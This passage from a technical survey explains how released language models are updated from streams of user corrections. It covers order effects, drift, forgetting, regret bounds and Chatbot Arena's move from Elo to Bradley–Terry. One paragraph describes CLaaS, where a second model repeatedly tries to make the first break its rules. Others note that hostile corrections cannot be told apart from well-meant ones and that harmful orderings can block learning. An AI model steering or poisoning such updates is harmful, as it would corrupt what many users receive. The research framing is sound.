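# Drift and order effects when models learn from streams of user corrections

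## How a released model learns from its users' corrections

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The tokens it produces depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Most developers adjust the weights before release and then leave them alone until the next version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this train-then-fix in *Position*. Other developers keep training the released model on its users' reactions, so the model may change within a day.

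A correction here is any signal from a user that an output was right or wrong, such as a rewritten paragraph, a complaint, a thumbs up or down, or a decision to keep or undo a suggestion. Corrections form a stream when they arrive one after another and the model changes along the way. Training on a stream is attractive because the data costs little and comes from real use, but the same corrections in a different order can produce a different model. Small updates can also add up to a change nobody intended (drift), and later training can erase earlier abilities or safety behaviour (forgetting).

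### One correction, followed through the loop

Suppose a user asks a model whether water is wet and asks for a YES or NO answer. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet. The user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

This example comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, who turn such a complaint into a training signal without any human labeller. They run the same model on the original question a second time, now with the complaint added to the prompt, and check how probable each token of the old answer has become. The score of token $i$ is

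$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave that token when it first answered, and $q_i$ the probability it gives the same token with the complaint in view. Tokens that look worse in the light of the complaint, here the needless explanation, get a negative score. The update makes those tokens less likely and makes tokens with positive scores more likely. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the scores would have stayed near zero and the model would hardly have moved.

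The new version then goes into service, and the next person who wants a one-word answer is a little more likely to get one. That person reacts to text the new version wrote, so each update affects which corrections arrive afterwards, which doesn't happen with a fixed dataset. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change the tastes it is supposed to predict.

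### What a reaction reveals

According to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), only 1 to 3% of users are willing to press the rating buttons, and these users often hold extreme opinions. A model therefore has to learn mostly from what users type next. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such messages into one positive kind and four negative ones. As *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the negative kinds, a user may rephrase the request, point out an error, point out an error and explain how to fix it, or ask for something the answer left out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found praise only nine times in the first 300 conversations they labelled by hand.

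Larger counts come from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 26.5% of user messages retried an earlier request and gave some feedback, while 1.25% expressed approval. The DRIFT team counted whole conversations from the same source and found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Both studies used a language model to label the data. Their figures for corrections differ partly because Jin and colleagues also count messages that only add a detail to the request. Both still found more negative feedback than positive, so a model trained on this stream would learn mostly from complaints.

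The kinds of correction differ a good deal in how much they reveal.

| Correction | What it reveals | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | A complete text the user prefers | Which of the edits mattered, and whether other users would want them |
| Complaint with a reason | That the answer failed, and roughly where | The wording of a good answer |
| Rating, or complaint without a reason | One bit, good or bad | The cause |
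| Silent behaviour, such as keeping or undoing a suggestion | A probable verdict | Whether the user judged the output at all |

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around this difference. A separate judge model reads each reaction and votes several times on whether the preceding step was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes a score. The judge then checks whether the reaction also contains a usable hint. "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" also yields a direction for change. The system trains on both scores and hints because almost every turn yields a score but only some yield a hint.

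A single message can also mix corrections and requests that need different treatment. In an example from *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a user corrects a fact, insists on a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests a poem. Every valid answer to the original task must get the fact and the length right, so the model should learn both as default behaviour. The analogy is a matter of taste, and a model that learned it as a general rule would give kitchen analogies to people who don't want them. The request for a poem isn't feedback on the earlier answer. The paper's method, SLIFT, separates these parts before training.

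### From signal to update

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate. Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ and answers a bare YES with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the loss is $-\log p$. If $p$ starts at 0.20, the gradient is $-(1-p) = -0.80$. A step size of 0.5 raises $w$ by 0.40, which brings $p$ to 0.27. Repeating the same correction raises $w$ by only 0.36, because the gradient depends on the current value of $w$. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step that shortens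 answers to yes-or-no questions may shorten other answers too.

Methods differ mainly in the loss. **Supervised fine-tuning** takes a target text and makes the model more likely to produce it. A user's rewrite works well as the target, but a thumbs down provides no text to imitate. Imitating the wrong text can make the model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the assistant's answers in logged conversations, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Older, weaker models had written some of those answers, and many of the answers had drawn complaints.

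**Preference tuning** uses comparisons. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped one from the toy example, $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed earlier version. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It depends only on this relative change, so both answers can become less likely while the loss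 falls. Related methods such as KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) use single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, which fits a rating button better.

**Reinforcement learning** starts from an answer the model produced and a reward $r$ for that answer. The update follows $r \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so a positive reward makes the answer more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. This works best with on-policy data, meaning answers written by the version being trained. After a few updates, the stored answers no longer come from the current version, and the trainer has to discard them or reduce their influence. The boundary between reinforcement learning and preference tuning is loose in practice, and Jin and colleagues classify DPO as reinforcement learning.

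Any of these losses can be used to train all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights that trains while the original ones stay frozen. The usual type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Where the lesson goes, and how often

If the update changes the weights of a model that all users share, one person's correction alters the answers other people get. A developer can avoid this by giving each user a separate adapter. The developer can also leave the weights frozen and store the lesson as text, which the model looks up when a similar case comes up.

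In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested written memory with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the system stored a short rule for what to do in a given situation. When the feedback was only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. With a full correction after each failure, it was 2.6 times. The conditions were favorable, since the feedback was never wrong and the system saw the same 97 tasks four times. They left the weights unchanged because of the cost of training, the risk of forgetting, and the need to repeat the safety checks after every update. However, every agent connected to the memory shares it, so a bad rule could still reach other people.

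Developers also choose how often to update. The basic procedure of Kleine Buening and colleagues changes the weights after each user message. OpenClaw-RL keeps answering users while judging and training run separately, and swaps in new weights at set moments. Others collect reactions into batches. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes producing a new version of its coding model every five hours. A slower option is to pool everything collected so far and retrain from the start. The trainer can then shuffle the corrections, which removes most of the direct effect of their order. An indirect effect remains because users were correcting answers written by earlier versions of the model.

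### Systems that have done it

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) was an early demonstration with live users. In its game, a person types instructions to a computer-controlled partner and presses a good or bad button while it moves. The researchers converted the presses into rewards of plus or minus one and, after each round, retrained the partner from scratch on all the data so far. Over eleven rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. When the researchers put the original version back into play beside the final one, its score had risen from 66.7% to 70.4% because people had learned to give instructions it could follow. The researchers estimated that this adaptation by users accounted for about a fifth of the overall improvement. Few later studies check for this effect.

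Conversation logs allow similar training without a live product. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the user's follow-up, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. They call this reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). On requests from WildChat users, another AI model rated the trained model's answers above ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Most of the benefit depended on filtering. In one comparison, the gain was 23.4 points when a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was used to discard poor examples, but only 2.5 points without it. The corrections the model learns from therefore depend partly on how the reward model scores them.

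DRIFT uses only users' complaints. It treats the answer a user complained about as the rejected one, and the current model, shown the complaint, writes a new answer to serve as the preferred one. Nobody checks that the new answer is better. For the smaller of two models, the win rate on a standard test rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% on a version that corrects for answer length. Wang and colleagues also tested a rival method that uses answers users had liked as the preferred ones, and it made the model worse with each round. RLHI and DRIFT both learned from fixed logs, so neither tested returning the updated model to its users and collecting their new reactions.

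Two systems from 2026 train a model on its own experience and then use the updated model to gather more, with simulated environments in place of people. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) let a model play small grid games without knowing the rules and write down what it learned. They then used distillation, training the model without the notes to match the output probabilities it produced with the notes in its prompt. They repeated the cycle with the updated model. A small model's success rate on one game rose from 7.3% to 31.1%.

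Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, trained an adapter in the background while a second model repeatedly tried to get the first to break its rules. The first model's rate of resisting rose from 27.2% to 75.2%, compared with 24.1% when earlier examples were placed in its prompt instead. The adapter also lost less of what it had learned on earlier scenarios. The system reuses stored episodes for many updates, and more reuse helped up to a point, then destabilised training. Both results depend on feedback that a program can check, and feedback from users is less reliable.

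In another test, Kleine Buening and colleagues had a simulated user express one set of preferences for 250 interactions and then reverse them, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. That is what the method should do when one person has changed their mind. In a shared model, however, the two halves of the stream could come from groups of users who disagree, and the model might end up following whichever group came last. Does the order of corrections matter in general, and how much? Each update is small and may look harmless on inspection, but do the updates cancel out, or do they add up to something no user asked for? And who can steer the result, given Kleine Buening and colleagues' warning that their training signal cannot by itself separate well-meant corrections from hostile ones?

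## Why the same corrections in a different order give a different model

Training is order-dependent if the same corrections, arriving in a different order, leave behind a different final model. A model with a single number is enough to see how this happens. Let $x$ stand for how long answers should be, from 0 (very short) to 1 (very long), and let each correction $c$ be one user's vote for a value. After each vote the model moves part of the way toward it:

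$$x \leftarrow x + s\,(c - x)$$

Here $s$ is the step size, the share of the distance covered each time. This is an ordinary gradient step on the loss $\tfrac12(x-c)^2$.

### One number and twenty corrections

The same rule, written as $(1-s)x + sc$, makes the loss of old information visible. Each new correction shrinks the contribution of everything before it by a factor of $1-s$. After $T$ corrections the model is

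$$x_T = (1-s)^T x_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} s(1-s)^{T-t}\, c_t$$

so the correction at time $t$ keeps a weight of $s(1-s)^{T-t}$. With $s = 0.1$ the newest correction has a weight of 0.1, the one ten places earlier has 0.035, and the weight halves roughly every 6.6 corrections. This is recency weighting, and it follows from the constant step alone.

Now suppose the model starts at 0 and receives twenty corrections, ten saying 0 and ten saying 1.

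| Order of arrival | Final $x$ with $s = 0.1$ | Final $x$ with step $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 0s, then ten 1s | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Ten 1s, then ten 0s | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Alternating, starting with 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With the constant step, when users are evenly split, the model leans toward whichever group came last. Alternating the two groups removes most of this effect. If the alternation starts with 1 instead of 0, the model ends at 0.42, so changing which group goes first moves the result by 0.05, compared with 0.42 without alternation. The values are also slightly low because the starting point of 0 still has 12% of the weight.

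The right-hand column uses a step of 1 for the first correction, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, which gives the plain average of all corrections so far, and an average doesn't depend on order. For any step size $s$, the later of two neighbouring corrections weighs more if $1/s$ grows by less than one from the first to the second, and less if it grows by more than one. A constant step therefore favours late corrections, while a step that shrinks faster than the averaging rule favours early ones. Training runs often let the step size fall to zero, so the weights can rise over the early corrections and fall over the later ones. For example, if $s$ starts at 0.1 and falls in equal amounts toward zero over twenty corrections, the seventh correction gets the most weight.

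No step size gives both quick adaptation and a stable result. The averaging model weights all corrections equally, so it adapts slowly when users' wishes change. Suppose users give 1,000 corrections of 0 and then only corrections of 1. The averaging model needs another 1,000 corrections to reach 0.5, while the model with $s = 0.1$ passes 0.5 after seven. But the faster model never settles. If users are permanently and randomly split in half between 0 and 1, it keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, whereas the average is typically within 0.02 of the right value after 1,000 corrections.

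### Two corrections in a real network

In a language model, too, the effect of a correction depends on where the weights already are. For two corrections, we can calculate the gap between the two orders for almost any smooth loss. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two corrections' losses at the starting weights $\theta$, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be their curvature matrices (Hessians). Multiplying a curvature matrix by a small change in the weights closely approximates the resulting change in the gradient.

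Correction 1 moves the weights to $\theta - s g_1$. Correction 2 then acts at this new place, where its gradient is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2 - sH_2g_1$. The two steps together give

$$\theta_{12} \approx \theta - s(g_1 + g_2) + s^2 H_2 g_1$$

In the other order, the same reasoning gives $\theta - s(g_1+g_2) + s^2H_1g_2$. The terms in $s$ are identical and cancel, which leaves

$$\theta_{12} - \theta_{21} \approx s^2\,(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$$

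In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves that the error in this approximation is at most a constant times $s^3$, provided the curvature doesn't change abruptly near the starting point. The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two movements depends on which one comes first.

In the one-number model the curvature is 1 and the gap is exactly $s^2(c_2 - c_1)$, or 0.01 for a single 0 and a single 1. Reversing "ten 0s, then ten 1s" takes 100 swaps of neighbouring corrections. Each swap moves the end point by at most 0.01, and together they add up to the full 0.42.

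The leading term vanishes when $H_2g_1 = H_1g_2$. This happens if the two corrections have the same loss, if each moves the weights only in directions that don't change the other's gradient, or if both losses are effectively linear, with zero curvature. It is not enough for the curvature matrices to commute. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) works through two bowl-shaped losses whose curvature matrices commute but whose lowest points differ, and finds that the two orders end a constant distance apart. As in the one-number model, this is because the losses pull the weights toward different points, and changing the order changes which pull comes last.

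Users notice the difference in weights only through the model's behaviour. If $g_E$ is the gradient of a third loss, such as the loss on a task neither correction was about, then the two orders differ on that loss by about $s^2\, g_E \cdot (H_2g_1 - H_1g_2)$. A developer can use the sign to see which order is better for that task. Sweeney tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on pairs of task types in both orders and measuring the loss on a third type. With one step on each task type, the formula correctly predicted the better order in 471 of 480 cases of supervised fine-tuning and 352 of 356 cases of DPO. With 20 steps on each, the formula's value at the starting weights still gave the right order in 73% and 72% of cases respectively. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, the full formula was right 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a simpler rule based only on how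 well the gradients align. Curvature therefore helps predict the better order, although these tests trained only part of the last layer.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured the same gap in adapters on nine models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. When they computed the formula from the same examples they trained on, the measured gap was typically 1.002 times the predicted one. The step size at which the gap reaches a tenth of the distance that the two updates cover together varied about a thousandfold between models and pairs of tasks. For more than a third of these combinations, order already mattered at step sizes where the effect of any single update was still easy to predict. A developer who checks updates one at a time could therefore find each one predictable and still miss the effect of their order.

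Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also tested whether the formula could forecast the effect of order. They estimated it on one sample of examples, trained in both orders on a second and measured the results on a third, and the forecast failed. Sweeney's results on held-out text look better, but both orders in those experiments used identical batches. User corrections are always new examples, so for now the formula is better at explaining why order matters than at predicting what a particular order will do.

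### Optimisers that remember

The derivation assumes that each update uses only the current gradient, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. On the same 1,020 trials with Llama-3.2-1B, the formula was right 81.5% of the time after 20 plain gradient steps per source and only 57.1% after 20 AdamW steps, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

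In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney works out why. The simplest optimiser with memory, momentum, keeps a running average $m$ and moves the weights by it:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - s\,m$$

Each gradient enters the momentum average once but keeps moving the weights for many steps. By the end of a window of $K$ updates, the gradient at position $r$ has made a fraction $1 - \beta^{K-r+1}$ of its total contribution to the weights. With the usual $\beta = 0.9$ and 16 updates, that fraction is 0.815 for the first gradient and 0.100 for the last. AdamW gives practically the same profile. The terms proportional to the step size $s$ therefore no longer cancel when two gradients are swapped. Halving the step size only about halves the gap between two orders, whereas with plain gradient steps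 it would cut the gap to a quarter.

This gives early corrections more weight, but only for a while. The remaining 90% of the last gradient's effect arrives with the updates that follow, unless training stops there or the developer clears the optimiser's memory between batches. So for a model that updates every few hours, how much the last corrections in each batch count depends partly on whether the developer keeps that memory.

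Order can affect results even when nobody arranges it on purpose. Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code examples, training on each with 25 different shuffles. A developer who compared the mixtures using one shuffle of each would have picked the wrong one in 16.5% of cases at the lowest step size and 43.7% at the highest. The differences in loss were a few thousandths at most, so random order decided little other than near-ties. By Sweeney's formula, a developer would need to average over about 8 shuffles per mixture to detect the difference reliably at the lowest step size, and more than 170 at the highest.

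Deliberately chosen orders can have a much larger effect. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Every run used the same training examples. With two orders that stayed the same from pass to pass, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems, in 487 and 659 passes. With a fresh shuffle for every pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Another order, designed to be harmful, prevented learning altogether. LeDoux explains these results with the same curvature term as above. Under random shuffling, the term's contributions point in different directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Under a repeated pattern, the contributions can line up, and their sum can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

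This toy task involves hundreds of passes over one dataset, while a model normally trains on each correction in a stream only once. But live streams have regular patterns. For instance, users in one region may send corrections at the same hours every day, and the effects of that order wouldn't average out as they do with random shuffling.

### What regret measures, and what it leaves open

The mathematical theory of learning from streams mostly studies a different quantity, regret. It is the learner's total loss over the stream minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

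$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) \;-\; \min_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

Here $f_t$ is the loss that correction $t$ defines, and $x_t$ is the model in use when that correction arrives. Low regret means that learning from the corrections as they arrived added little loss compared with knowing them all beforehand.

For plain gradient descent there is a short proof that regret stays low. It assumes that the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), that no gradient is longer than $G$, and that no two allowed models are further apart than $D$. If a step would leave the allowed region, the learner returns to the nearest point inside. For any fixed model $u$, one step then changes the squared distance to $u$ as follows:

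$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2s\,g_t\cdot(x_t-u) + s^2G^2$$

Convexity implies that $f_t(x_t) - f_t(u)$ is at most $g_t\cdot(x_t-u)$. Summing over all the steps makes the intermediate distances cancel, and what remains is

$$R_T \le \frac{D^2}{2s} + \frac{sG^2T}{2}$$

With $s = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, the right-hand side equals $GD\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per correction shrinks toward zero as the stream gets longer. If the length of the stream is unknown, the learner can use the shrinking step $D/(G\sqrt{t})$ instead. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound of $\tfrac32 GD\sqrt{T}$ for this step size. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the corrections, so the bound holds for every order, including one picked by an opponent.

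Order can change the final model a lot even when regret is well within the bound, as the twenty corrections from before show. The best fixed value is 0.5 in either order, with a total loss of 2.5. With $s = 0.1$, the learner that sees the 0s first has a total loss of 2.31, and the one that sees the 1s first has 3.29. Their regrets are −0.19 and 0.79, both far below the bound, which is 6 here. (Regret can be negative because a model that changes may have a lower total loss than any fixed model.) Yet the first learner ends at 0.65 and the second at 0.23. The bound limits only how much each learner's total loss over the stream can exceed that of the best fixed value, which is the same for every order, so it doesn't limit how far apart two learners may end up.

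A learner can also have high regret even when order doesn't affect its final model. A learner called follow-the-leader always switches to the model that would have done best on all past corrections, so their order doesn't affect its final model as long as there is a single best one. In the textbook's example, the model is a number between −1 and 1, the first loss is $\tfrac12 x$, and the later losses alternate between $-x$ and $x$. Follow-the-leader keeps jumping between −1 and 1 and is wrong every time, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream. Retraining from scratch on all corrections after each new one resembles follow-the-leader and has the same weakness when the evidence is finely balanced.

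Sometimes one update rule has both low regret and order independence. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) restates the known results that $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate in general, but that regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ when every loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount. The one-number model meets this condition, and the averaging rule, with its step size of $1/t$, achieves the slower growth. Its order independence comes from the averaging, not from the regret bound. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the regret bound can serve as a guide for such models but isn't guaranteed to hold.

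### When the right answer moves

A fixed rival is the wrong yardstick if users' wishes change. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, instead compare the learner with a moving target $u_1, \dots, u_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t), \qquad P = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t - u_{t-1}\|$$

The path length $P$ is the total distance the target travels. Since a target that stands still is a special case, *Online Learning* (2019), another textbook, calls guarantees of this kind strictly stronger than ordinary ones. They are also harder to get, and the difficulty increases with the distance travelled. For gradient descent with a constant step, the bound is

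$$\frac{7D^2}{4s} + \frac{DP}{s} + \frac{sTG^2}{2}$$

The first two terms grow as the step shrinks, because the learner lags behind the target, while the last term grows with the step, because the learner overreacts to each correction. With $D = G = 1$ and 1,000 corrections, the bound is lowest at a step of about 0.06 if the target never moves, and at about 0.15 if the target crosses the whole range ten times.

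Nobody knows in advance how much users will change their minds, so Zhang and colleagues run several learners side by side, each with a different step size, and average their outputs, giving more weight to those that have done well. This matches the best possible growth rate, $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, without requiring $P$ in advance. For a million corrections, their scheme needs eleven learners. That takes little compute for a small model, but a language model would need eleven copies, or at least eleven adapters.

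Some order dependence is desirable. If the 1s came last because users changed their minds, then 0.65 is a better answer than 0.5, and a larger step would be better still. If they came last because a different group of people happened to log in that afternoon, 0.5 is the better answer. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a developer needs other information to tell them apart, such as who sent each correction.

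### Ratings from a stream of votes

Chatbot Arena faced this choice in public. Visitors to the site compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. It began with Elo, the system chess federations use. After each vote, the rating $R_A$ of model A changes by

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(y - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

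where $y$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $p$ is the chance of winning that the ratings implied beforehand. Model B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. This is the one-number rule again, with $K$ as the step size.

Suppose two models start with equal Elo ratings, then one wins ten votes in a row and the other wins the next ten. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, the model that won last finishes about 130 points ahead. That gap implies that it would win 68% of future votes, although each model has won half the votes so far. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration from the site's notebook in which replaying the real votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

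*Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the group that ran the site, describes how the group dealt with this. It had noticed from the start that the ratings varied considerably. It first tried to find a $K$ small enough to keep the ratings stable but large enough to let new models rise quickly. It then shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results, which stabilised the ratings but made the error margins too wide. In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes collected, it replaced Elo with a Bradley–Terry model. This model uses the same formula for $p$ but is fitted by finding the ratings that make all the recorded votes together most likely, so the order of the votes has no effect. In the example above, both models would get the same rating.

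Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that if each model has a true, fixed strength, the fit to all votes converges to it as votes accumulate, but the running score doesn't. The one-number model likewise keeps fluctuating for as long as its step size stays constant.

The condition that strength stays fixed matters because companies can change the models behind their services without notice. LMSYS ran into this problem immediately. It had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4, and when it separated them, the older version rated 1201 and the newer 1152. LMSYS cautioned that a change in who was voting might explain part of the difference. Either way, a fit that ignores order would have given the two versions a single rating that was accurate for neither.

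A developer who pools all corrections and retrains from scratch makes a choice similar to LMSYS's. But unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, which has a single best answer that every correct calculation reaches, a neural network has no unique answer. Sweeney's experiments with shuffles suggest that two retrainings on the same pool will differ slightly.

### Early and late data in neural networks

The one-number model forgets smoothly and treats every correction alike. Networks don't, and experiments have found lasting effects of both late and early data.

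Recency is the easier one to observe. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw it when their model followed its simulated user's later preferences. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for traces of training order inside a model, Llama-3.2-1B. They trained it on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, replacing each name with a random string so that the model couldn't recognise anyone. Then they recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, as it read questions about these people. The average activations for the six sets lay in a line, in the order of training. A linear classifier could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people the classifier had not been trained on.

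When the researchers trained the model on one of the older sets again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line. More training on a set pushed it further in the same direction, so the line reflects the amount of exposure as well as its timing. After they trained the model for 30 passes on all six sets shuffled together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on the shuffled mixture from the beginning showed no trace of training order. After a little extra training, a model could report which of two stages a name came from with 80% accuracy.

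This is evidence that training order leaves a trace in the model that later shuffling doesn't fully remove. Whether the trace affects ordinary answers is unknown. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use it without special training, and their experiments used an artificial dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Nikishin and colleagues described the opposite effect, primacy bias, in 2022 for reinforcement learning with neural networks. Their agents fitted their earliest experiences too closely and then learned less from better ones later. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experience helped.

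Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, asked whether size protects a network from order effects. They define primacy sensitivity as the gap in performance on a target task, once performance has stopped improving, between a network that trained on something else first and one that trained on the target first. In their cleanest experiment, small image classifiers spent 30,000 updates learning random labels, which teach nothing useful, and then 120,000 updates, three quarters of them on the real task. The smallest networks ended up clearly worse than networks of the same size that had started on the real task. The gap shrank almost to nothing as network size increased.

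By the end, the networks had mostly forgotten the random labels from early training, yet the small ones still did worse on the real task, so remembering the early data explains little of the damage. In small networks, the units most active on the early data were also heavily involved in the later task. Larger networks had more unused units to draw on. The small networks had enough capacity to learn the task when they started with it, but earlier training left them too few unused units.

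Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of each run was either English or something else (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half was always three-quarters English. At every size, the models that began with something else ended with a higher loss on English. This is weaker evidence about order than it appears, because the English-first models also saw more English overall, in 87.5% of their updates compared with 37.5% for the others. The amount of data also grew with model size, so the language experiments can't show whether larger models are better protected.

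To fix this, they replaced a share of the updates, 30% in the main tests, with examples from the later data, starting at the beginning of training. This lowered the English loss in every combination they tried. The method requires having some of the later data in advance, so a developer training on live corrections can't use it.

Differences in spare capacity could reconcile these results. A network with plenty of spare capacity and a constant step size should mostly behave like the one-number model, giving later corrections more weight. This is probably the usual situation when a large language model learns from a modest number of corrections. Early data should gain weight when capacity is tight, as it may be for a small adapter trained on a long stream, or when the step size falls faster than it does under the averaging rule. None of these experiments used corrections from real users, whose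 early corrections also influence which corrections come later.

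## Forgetting and drift in models simple enough to solve

The one-number model shows why late corrections can outweigh early ones, but a model needs at least two weights to get better at one task while getting worse at another. If such a model is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of the input's features, we can calculate exactly how much training on later tasks increases the error on earlier ones, and which task orders cause no increase.

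### What counts as forgetting, and what counts as drift

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, define forgetting as the current model's average loss on the tasks it has already seen:

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} L_t(w_k)$$

A task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs, so it can represent one correction or a batch of them. $L_t$ is the squared error on task $t$, and $w_k$ denotes the weights after training on $k$ tasks. In this setting the model reaches zero loss on each task when it trains on it, so any loss on an old task comes from later training. If a model doesn't reach zero loss, the natural measure of forgetting is the increase in loss since it finished training on the task, $L_t(w_k) - L_t(w_t)$.

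Measuring forgetting requires the right answers to old tasks. Measuring drift requires a reference model $\pi_0$ and a list of behaviours that the updates should leave alone. Let $B$ be a set of test prompts for those behaviours, and let $d$ measure how much two models' answers differ. Drift after $k$ updates is then

$$D_k = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} d\big(\pi_k(x), \pi_0(x)\big)$$

Intended adaptation is change in behaviour that isn't on the list. The developer should write the list before training starts, because afterwards they could describe almost any change as intended.

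A model can also become less accurate without changing. If it names a country's president correctly and the country then elects someone else, its loss goes up while $D_k$ stays at zero. Machine-learning papers often call this kind of change in the world concept drift. What users want can change too. Suhr and Artzi could separate such changes from changes in the model because they redeployed the original model alongside the final one in their game.

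Random fluctuation is harder to separate from drift, since it also moves the model away from the reference. One check is to repeat the training several times, shuffling the corrections within each day but keeping the days in order. Drift is the part of the change that has the same direction in every run. It also grows faster than random fluctuation: a thousand changes of 0.001 add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 0.03 if their directions are random.

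Suppose a model becomes blunter over a year because 70% of its users keep asking for blunter answers. For those users this is adaptation, at least on the kinds of request they complained about. But everyone shares the model, so the other 30% get blunter answers too, and someone who wants help with a condolence letter may get a brusque reply that nobody requested. If the developer's list includes the tone used with people who haven't asked for a change, the same updates count as adaptation for the first group and drift for the second; otherwise, the measured drift is zero.

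The definition makes the complaint measurable, but it doesn't specify whose wishes count as the intention. Measuring forgetting doesn't settle this either, because the model would now do worse on old corrections in favor of politeness even if the people who sent them have since changed their minds.

### Learning as a chain of projections

Consider a toy model that computes the bluntness of an answer as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is how technical the request is and $x_2$ is how personal it is. If all users agree that technical matters call for a bluntness of 1 and personal matters for 0, the weights $w^* = (1, 0)$ satisfy everyone.

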